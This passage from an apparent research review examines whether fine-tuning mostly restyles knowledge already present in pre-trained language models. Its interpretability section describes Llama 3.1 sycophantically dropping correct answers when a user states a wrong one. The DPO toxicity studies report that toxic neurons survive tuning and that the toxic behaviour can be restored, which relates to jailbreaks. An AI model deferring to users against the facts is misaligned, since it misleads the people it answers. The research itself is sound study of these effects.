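Gekhman and colleagues think that training the model to state facts it has no basis for teaches it a habit of stating things without a basis. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes the errors to forgetting, in which new facts interfere with how the network stores old ones. The damage to unrelated types of question fits the first explanation well, but interference could also cause it.

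*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) bears on this dispute because it found that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced the false answers. A few examples could hardly reteach a model everything it had lost, so at least some of the old knowledge must have survived but wasn't being used. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes other evidence that recall is a bigger obstacle to factual accuracy than storage. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers, but *Stick to What You Know* also lists studies that found the same harm from unknown facts in longer answers and in instruction data.

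#### Borrowed phrases and long answers

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) investigated what causes false statements in ordinary chat answers. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of additional weights. GPT-4 rated the answers of models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual than those of fully tuned models trained on up to 326,000. Training the LoRA models on more data did not improve them.

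Human experts marked false or useless phrases in the fully tuned models' answers and searched for them in the training data. They traced 87% of a sample of 1,000 phrases to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from the LoRA models. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model gave an answer that drew on training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The experts had to judge whether a training example had caused a phrase, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the two methods is large.

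The style of the training answers can also lead a model to make false statements. The answers in the LIMA data are long and expert, and a smaller LLaMA model trained on them often began correctly and then invented details to reach a similar length. When the model was trained instead on versions shortened by GPT-4, its answers were less detailed but more accurate.

Ghosh and colleagues state in their summary that instruction tuning "fails to enhance knowledge or skills". That claim is broader than their evidence, since they used general-purpose public datasets and did not study RLHF or DPO. They accept that data for a particular task or field might teach new skills. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 outperformed all of their models, which they attribute to RLHF or to more and better data.

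#### Facts that do get in

Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model new facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for their Llama 3 model's pre-training data. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a multihop question, such as who that artist's father is. They fine-tuned two models on the direct questions and answers. Before this, they had trained one of the models to reason through multihop questions about older facts.

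| Model | Direct questions | Multihop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 12% |
| Base model, tuned on the events | 65% | 37% |
| Base model, given the event in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Reasoning-trained model | 32% | 27% |
| Reasoning-trained model, tuned on the events | 81% | 55% |
| Reasoning-trained model, given the event in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

The scores on direct questions partly reflect memorisation, because the models had trained on those questions. The multihop scores, which roughly doubled or tripled, are better evidence of usable knowledge. Earlier training in reasoning helped at every stage, even before either model had seen the news. That early gain must reflect better use of what the model already knew, or better guessing. The reasoning-trained model did better with the event in its prompt than after training on it.

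These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues. Fine-tuning can add facts, but it does so slowly and can damage older knowledge, though the news experiment did not test for such damage. Developers often avoid the problem. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta matched the Llama 3 fine-tuning data to what the model already knew, and *Stick to What You Know* describes adding the relevant facts through further pre-training before supervised fine-tuning. The second approach did not work well on the 100 news events, where further training on plain text raised the base model's multihop score only to 16%.

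### Imitating a stronger model

In early 2023 many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this claim by fine-tuning base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

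Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The model matched ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The imitation models also produced less toxic text, because they had learned ChatGPT's way of declining requests. But their scores on tests of knowledge and programming stayed flat or fell as the researchers added data, while larger base models did steadily better.

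| Training data | Natural Questions, 7 billion parameters | Natural Questions, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31% on this test of factual questions. Training on the narrow dataset closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while training on the broad one widened it. Format probably accounts for some of both changes, because the test counts only answers that match the expected words exactly, which penalises chatty replies, and the answers in the narrow dataset were a few words long. The scores are therefore a rough guide to how much each model knew. Gudibande and colleagues also warned that imitating a better-informed model may teach a weaker one to guess, and the later work on unknown facts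 supported this concern.

Distillation from reasoning models has since been far more successful. *RLKD* (2025) reports that DeepSeek considerably improved smaller models' reasoning by training them on output from its R1 model, and that a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 17,000 worked solutions nearly matched OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics and programming. *LIMO* (2025) fine-tuned a model on only 817 examples. The model gained 40.5 percentage points across ten benchmarks and beat models trained on 100 times as much data.

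Accuracy on problems with known answers rose in these cases, so raters' preference for a confident style cannot explain the gains. A long solution also shows steps that the student model can reuse on other problems, such as dividing a problem into parts, checking a result and starting again after a mistake, whereas a chat answer about history transfers a few facts. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites studies showing that student models can learn even from solutions that contain factual errors, and some researchers think the logical structure of a solution matters more than whether each step is right.

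The number of examples can understate the amount of fine-tuning data. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that LIMO's solutions average 7,126 tokens, so its 817 examples contain about 5.8 million tokens, nearly eight times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples. *LIMO* also hypothesizes that a few demonstrations are enough provided that pre-training has already given the model thorough knowledge of the subject. This condition may explain why the Llama and Mistral models, which learned from short solutions to school problems, still benefited from thousands of examples. In distillation, the teacher's ability caps the student's, and a student may fail to learn from solutions that are too complex for it.

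### What success with few examples implies

LIMA's fine-tuning data contained about 750,000 tokens, the length of a handful of novels. This was too little text to hold the knowledge of recipes, history and programming that the model used to answer 300 varied prompts, so that knowledge must have come from pre-training. This is the soundest conclusion from small-data experiments, and it does not depend on who judged the answers.

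Fine-tuning can change more than the surface of an answer. A small dataset can teach a model the format of writing out intermediate steps, and a model that adopts it solves problems it would otherwise get wrong. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on facts that the model recalled only some of the time, not on those it knew best. Both sets taught the same format, so the choice of examples affected how well the model used what it knew.

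LIMA's grades levelled off when Zhou and colleagues added more questions from the same website, but adding 30 conversations, a new kind of example, greatly improved the model. FLAN likewise kept improving as the variety of tasks grew. More data can therefore still help after a plateau if it adds variety. A commercial assistant has to handle many kinds of request, including hostile ones, and refuse the dangerous ones far more reliably than four times in five. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have had good reason to use far more than 1,000 examples for GPT-4 and Claude 2, even if the superficial alignment hypothesis were true.

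Whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is true depends partly on how one defines it. Few of these experiments count against it if "almost entirely" allows for some new facts and more reliable reasoning, but several do if the phrase rules these out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the lack of a precise definition, and proposes one based on the length of the shortest program that makes a pre-trained model perform well.

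## Experiments that replace fine-tuning with prompts or very small updates

LIMA's 1,000 examples still amount to several novels' worth of text. Other researchers have tried to make a base model behave like a tuned one with much less, such as a prompt of three examples, three hand-written rules or a change to 13 numbers in the network. Where this works, fine-tuning needs to add only a little information, because the prompt, rules or numbers can hold only a little. That information may still change the model's behaviour a lot.

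### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how often a tuned model and its base model disagree about the next token. Their method has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a request, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the same context (the request and the tuned model's answer so far) and ranks all possible next tokens.
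3. The researchers look up the base model's rank for the token that the tuned model chose. They call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is lower.

In a comparison of Llama 2's chat and base models on 1,000 requests, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. In this pair and two others, fewer than 8% of positions were shifted, meaning that the chat model's token fell outside the base model's top three. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". Tokens that stated facts seldom shifted. For one request whose answer was the Chihuahua, the base model also ranked the breed's name first, along with most of the details about its size. The models disagreed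 most in the first few tokens of a response and less after that.

The method makes agreement more likely because the base model is given the tuned model's preceding words before each prediction. After "Thank you for asking! The", even a model that would never have begun this way is likely to continue with an answer. The comparison therefore shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would start one. Hewitt and colleagues add that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which of the other 5% to change, and how.

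### A few tokens can decide the result

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba tested how much such rare disagreements matter. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, using the SimpleRL and DAPO recipes. Next-token probabilities had barely changed at more than 98% of positions in the SimpleRL version and more than 83% in the DAPO one.

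The researchers then had one model generate a solution but took the next token from the other model wherever the two differed strongly. They measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Main writer | Source of the other tokens | Tokens replaced per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
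| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Replacing about 30 tokens erased all of SimpleRL's gains, even though the replacements were mostly plausible in context. A low share of shifted tokens is therefore poor evidence that training had little effect. It fits better with the idea that training reweights existing options, since at the strongly changed positions the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. But the experiment doesn't show how to do without training, because it needed the trained model to identify the positions and supply the tokens.

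*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same ranking method to reasoning and mathematics tests and found that 5.5% of positions shifted after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.2% after GRPO. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also reports much larger shifts from supervised fine-tuning, including on requests unrelated to mathematics.

In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. They compared a reasoning model with smaller models from the same family. The share of tokens on which the smaller models disagreed with the reasoning model fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The disagreements were concentrated at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The reasoning model had 32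 billion parameters and the others 1.5 billion, so size could explain some of the disagreement. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason disagreed much less.

### Three examples in place of fine-tuning

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to begin its answers and what style to use, a prompt might do the same. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, URIAL, with general instructions for an assistant and three requests with model answers. The requests are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organised, usually with a numbered list and a closing summary. The answer about the friend expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long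 and stays the same for every user.

GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the average on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Request only | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
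| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

GPT-4 scored about 4.8. The prompt also raised the smaller Llama 2's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and a version with eight examples raised it to 4.97.

The style of the examples accounted for much of the improvement. The smaller Llama 2 averaged only 3.18 when given ordinary examples with short, plain answers. The graders may have favored lists and friendly summaries, as GPT-4o did when it preferred a LIMA-tuned model that got far more mathematics problems wrong. People agreed with the automatic grades in 87.8% of paired comparisons, but style can sway people too. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for fine-tuning, which they think may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

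### The gap that remains

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had given them access to. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
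|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |

On the first turn, the prompt matched fine-tuning only for the last two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. With the prompt, GPT-4 scored one point lower than its fine-tuned version on the first turn and four points lower on the second. The judge may have favoured the tuned GPT-4 because its writing resembles the judge's own, but the gap was similar for Llama 3.

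A simple change to URIAL's prompt partly fixes the second-turn problem. Its examples contain only one exchange each, and adding a follow-up to each raised a smaller Llama 3.1 model's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Using more examples also helped, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30.

These experiments compare a short prompt with all of a developer's post-training. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, using from 3 to 4,000 of them. With high-quality examples, the two methods produced almost identical first-turn scores. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, where the prompted models did worse than base models given no examples. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning therefore generalized better than prompting to multi-turn conversations, which the examples did not include.

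URIAL succeeded partly because Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repeated ones. With those settings, another version of Mistral scored about 6.5 on the first turn with no examples, about 7.0 with URIAL and 8.1 after official tuning. Random sampling made the base model much worse, but the tuned model did well under all the settings tested. Comparing the models only at the base model's best settings hides this reliability, which matters in a commercial product.

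### Instruction following as a by-product

Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on answers alone, and the models learned to follow instructions. The table gives these models' win rates on AlpacaEval against the same base model tuned on LIMA's requests and answers.

| Training data | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
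| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model fine-tuned only on school mathematics gave sensible answers about how US states got their names, though it often ended them with the marks that precede a final number in its training data. The exception was the model fine-tuned on chess, which replied to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

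To explain the results, the researchers tested whether the base models could already match answers to requests. For pairs of requests, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of the answer to the other request. Base Llama 2 gave the correct answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The base model therefore matched answers to requests at least as well as the tuned one, but it gave both answers a low probability because it gave more probability to other kinds of text. Training on answers of almost any kind makes that other text less likely.

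Zhao and colleagues found a similar result with prompts. Giving the model three example answers without their questions worked nearly as well as giving it complete examples (scores of 6.94 and 6.99 for Mistral), while giving it three questions without answers lowered the score from 6.52 to 5.90.

Hewitt and colleagues then used three rules to adjust the base model's probabilities without any training. One steadily raised the chance of ending the answer as it grew longer, another penalised tokens already used, and the third raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. Llama 2 with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, about as many as it won after training on mathematics or poems. Removing any one rule cut this to between 10% and 16%. Two of the rules only stop the model from rambling or repeating itself, so the base model may seem not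 to understand instructions partly because it doesn't end its answers.

A win rate of 24.4% is far below 50%, and many of the answers were merely reasonable. Developers also increasingly include instructions and answers in pre-training data, which would make the findings less surprising. The OLMo results are less affected by this problem because its developers had not intentionally included such data.

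### Training 13 numbers

A prompt changes none of the model's weights. Very small updates do change them, but leave hardly any room for new content. LoRA usually trains millions of additional numbers in a model with billions. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to a handful with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces each weight matrix W with:

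W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix and describe the main directions in which it transforms its input. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers in v, and many weight matrices can share them, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a written solution has to learn its wording along with the useful parts, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

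They also trained the model on harder problems and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Numbers trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training just thirteen numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole network. Those numbers contain 208 bits, far too few to store solutions to thousands of problems or the rules of algebra. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method, with as few as one trained number, to derive mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems. Such guarantees are easier to prove for a small update because it can memorise very little.

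The model must therefore have had the mathematical ability before this training. That ability may not all have come from pre-training, because the model had already been instruction-tuned. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mainly teach the model to write longer solutions. The size of the gain on GSM8K also depends on the starting score. The 15-point gain started from 76%, but in the set-up used for harder problems the model started at 88.2%, and training 13 numbers raised its score only to 91.8%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen to perform equally well, and Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

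### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, restricted where the model could change rather than how much. They trained only the last layer of a base Llama 2 model, which converts the network's internal result into a score for each token, to reproduce the token probabilities of the official chat model. Because the earlier layers stayed the same, the model could restyle its output but could not process the text differently. They called what the layer learned superficial knowledge.

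The new layer eliminated harmful and toxic answers on their tests, as full tuning had done. On average, it recovered 78% of the chat models' improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% of that on GSM8K. In one bakery problem, the altered model set out the steps as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment's effect on safety is mostly superficial, but that reasoning requires deeper changes.

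### Measuring the information in a program

A prompt's tokens, an adapter's weights and the number of training examples are not directly comparable. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues convert them all into bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score when it can use the model:

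C(T at δ, given θ) = the smallest length of P for which P, using θ, scores at least δ

The program's length does not include the model's weights. Without access to a model, a program that solves 70% of school mathematics problems stated in ordinary English would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret the language. If a short program is enough with access to the model, most of the necessary information must be in the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that short programs can perform many complex tasks with access to a pre-trained model.

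Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers wrote many programs and recorded the length and score of each. They built them in three ways:

- *From data.* The program stores some training examples in compressed form, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the test questions. The model does the compression. A token to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one it considers 50% likely costs one bit and one it gives a chance of 1 in 1,024 costs ten.
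- *From adapter weights.* The program stores the results of earlier training as LoRA weights, usually at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model.
- *From a prompt.* The program stores a compressed prompt, such as a few worked examples, and puts it before each question.

For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, prompts scored best among the shortest programs, stored data among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

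Without adaptation, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of that length was ordinary code, since the script for a prompt-based program takes 3,704 bits. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and longer ones improved the score little further.

#### What post-training changed

The researchers repeated the measurements on smaller models before and after their official post-training. The best score they could get from the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as avoiding commas.

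The program length needed to reach the best scores changed even more. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Post-training had thus already provided most of the improvement that would otherwise require a long program. These figures measure how much easier it made the model's existing abilities to access.

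The higher best scores may reflect new ability. But each measured program length is only an upper bound, so there may be an undiscovered short program that gets 82.8% from the base version of SmolLM3. The post-training data for both models also included material from GSM8K's training set and exercises modelled on IFEval, which could explain part of the improvement. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and the before-and-after comparison covered only the two smaller models.

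The result also depends on what the measure counts. It excludes software libraries and the effort of finding the program, so a prompt has the same number of bits whether it took a month to discover or a minute to write.

#### Replies to critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the measure to answer earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, and took this as evidence against the hypothesis. The new definition is compatible with that finding because it sets no single threshold for success. A few hundred bytes may be enough to reach 72%, while a much higher score may require far more information.

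They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. On GSM8K, retraining that layer gave Olmo3-7B lower accuracy than other programs of similar length did. They also see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a change to the last layer can bring out.

Both sides have a point because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues examine how deep in the network a change must reach, while the program measure is the amount of information needed to specify the change. TinyLoRA shows that a change can reach throughout the network and still take little information to specify, since its 13 numbers take up 26 bytes but alter weight matrices throughout the model. Chen and colleagues' finding that better reasoning requires changes before the last layer is therefore compatible with those changes having a very short description.

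### Small in bits, large in use

A short prompt or a very small update can still take a lot of computation to find. Morris and colleagues trained TinyLoRA's 13 numbers on GSM8K by having the model write four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and they went through the set three times. One run therefore took 90,000 solutions, and they also tried several learning rates. Someone who has only the base model must do a similar search, or know what a good prompt looks like, before they can use the ability in the weights.

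A small amount of information can have a large practical effect. Olmo3-32B went from below 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics with a program shorter than many emails. URIAL shows the same for conversation, but a good short prompt can still fall well short of fine-tuning, as prompted GPT-4 scored four points below tuned GPT-4 on follow-up questions.

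## Comparisons of the network's internals before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare a network's internals before and after fine-tuning to see what changed. They need both sets of weights to do this, so most of the evidence comes from open models. The models below range from GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, to versions of Llama with 70 billion. None of the comparisons covers GPT-4 or Claude 2.

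### Tools for looking inside

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each token has an internal state, a list of often several thousand numbers, which every layer updates using two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Neurons respond to patterns in the state by each adding their own list of numbers to it. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

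A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal states to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the states contain that information, though the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each state into a few active "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

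To find out whether a component affects the answer, researchers have to intervene and see how the answer changes. They can set the component's output to zero (ablation), replace it with the output from another run (patching), or push the network's state in a chosen direction (steering).

### What carries over

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its tuned version too, according to several studies that Anthropic reviews in its account of the persona selection model. Most features therefore seem to keep their meaning. A few features, under 1% in one study, exist only in the tuned model. These new features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the special tokens of the chat template, all of which post-training deals with directly. Anthropic warns that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which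 case current methods would underestimate how much is new.

Probes give similar results. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotional content work equally well on base and tuned models, although tuning rearranges how the states encode emotion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested reuse more directly, by steering the finished chat model with directions linked to character traits in early pre-training checkpoints. These directions still produced the same traits. Post-training changed how strongly the traits appeared, and most of the suppression happened during DPO.

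### Opinions and answers in Llama 3.1

A component can survive fine-tuning and still gain influence. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, measured this for a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions in three versions:

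- *Plain.* The model sees a question and four choices, and correctly answers "D", helium.
- *With an opinion.* The user adds that the answer is "B", hydrogen, and the model switches to "B".
- *With swapped labels.* The user gives no opinion, but the letters B and D change places. The model again answers "B", which is now the correct letter for helium.

The second and third versions produce the same letter for different reasons, so comparing them separates the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of answering. The researchers patched the output of each attention head from the plain version into the other two and measured how far the model moved back towards "D", on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (a complete return).

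Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both cases, so they appear to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Some earlier heads mattered only when the user stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer, so the sycophancy rate started at 100%. Patching four of these earlier heads cut it to 13.5%.

In the same analysis of the base model, nine of the ten strongest answer heads were the same as in the tuned model, and their average effects were almost identical (0.118 and 0.117). Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were also the same, but the ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and only 0.051 in the base model. Fine-tuning had barely changed the retrieval of answers but had more than doubled the influence of the heads that carry the user's opinion.

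Choosing the heads that were strongest after tuning probably exaggerates the increase. A regression across the early heads gives a slope of 1.33, but measurement noise tends to lower such a slope, so the true increase may lie between the two figures. The prompts also differed, since the tuned model's used its chat template and the base model's were plain text. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is a clear example of fine-tuning changing behavior by strengthening something that had already formed in pre-training.

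### Bypassing toxic components

Fine-tuning can also make a component less active without removing it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these neurons promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting just one of these neurons' output directions from the model's final state made its text noticeably less toxic.

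The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. After the word "Holy", for example, the model's most likely next word changed from an expletive to "cow". Yet the weights had barely changed, and the toxic neurons would still have contributed the same content to the output if activated. Small changes across the network had shifted the states that reached these neurons, so the neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues also showed that the toxic behaviour could be restored, which helps explain why jailbreaks work.

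Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They patched the toxic neurons of four base models, including GPT-2 Medium, to match their activity after DPO. This reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2.5% to 16.5% in the three larger models, so quieter toxic neurons explain only part of the effect.

The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the network's internal state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. Patching only the neurons that moved it away lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

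In both studies, DPO left the toxic neurons' own weights almost unchanged. This supports OpenAI's view that harmful abilities remain latent after fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from training only against toxic language, which is much simpler than the post-training of a commercial assistant.

### What a model represents and what it answers

A model's answer can be wrong even though its internal states contain the right information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether post-training changes that information or how the model uses it. He compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their tuned versions. For each judgement, he measured how well a probe of the model's internal states separated two classes of text and how well the model's own answers did.

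His measure, d′, is 0 at chance. A value of 1 means the judge ranks about 76% of pairs correctly, a value of 2 means about 92%, and a negative value means it ranks most pairs the wrong way. Laubrock computed d′ from the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers, so a general bias toward "false" does not affect the result.

One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest measurable score was 4.54.

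| Model | Answers, base | Answers, tuned | Probe, base | Probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |

The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every base model, but the answers of four of the six models reflected this information poorly. Post-training largely fixed this problem in those four. The answers of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already reflected the information well before post-training, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse afterward. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions assigned most of their probability to words other than "true" and "false".

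Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the base models' answers were mostly close to chance. After post-training, the answers got worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, and d′ fell by 0.34 on average. However, only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings of the question that Laubrock tried.

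#### Where the change sits

Laubrock located these changes by swapping internal states between base and tuned models. From about the middle of the network onwards, the difference lay in the states for the tokens that follow the text, such as the request for a one-word answer. Swapping the states for the text itself had little effect at that depth. This fits the idea that post-training mainly changes how a model turns what it already represents into output.

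There were exceptions in the lower layers. Inserting the tuned OLMo 2's states for the negated statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had changed how this model represents a negated statement. The share never exceeded 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. On the authorship task, the states for the text accounted for part of the change in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

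The change also extended to earlier layers. When Laubrock joined the first eight layers of tuned Apertus to the remaining 24 layers of the base model, the combined model lost the base model's modest ability to recognise AI-written textbook summaries. Such hybrids sometimes did better or worse than both source models, so they are only a rough guide to where a change occurs. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that retraining only the output layer recovers just part of what fine-tuning does for reasoning.

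#### Teaching a model to use what it has

The training data may explain why the model's judgements of truth improved while its judgements of authorship declined. The supervised data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, and Laubrock found none that asked who had written a text. To test this explanation, he fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 authorship judgements about news articles.

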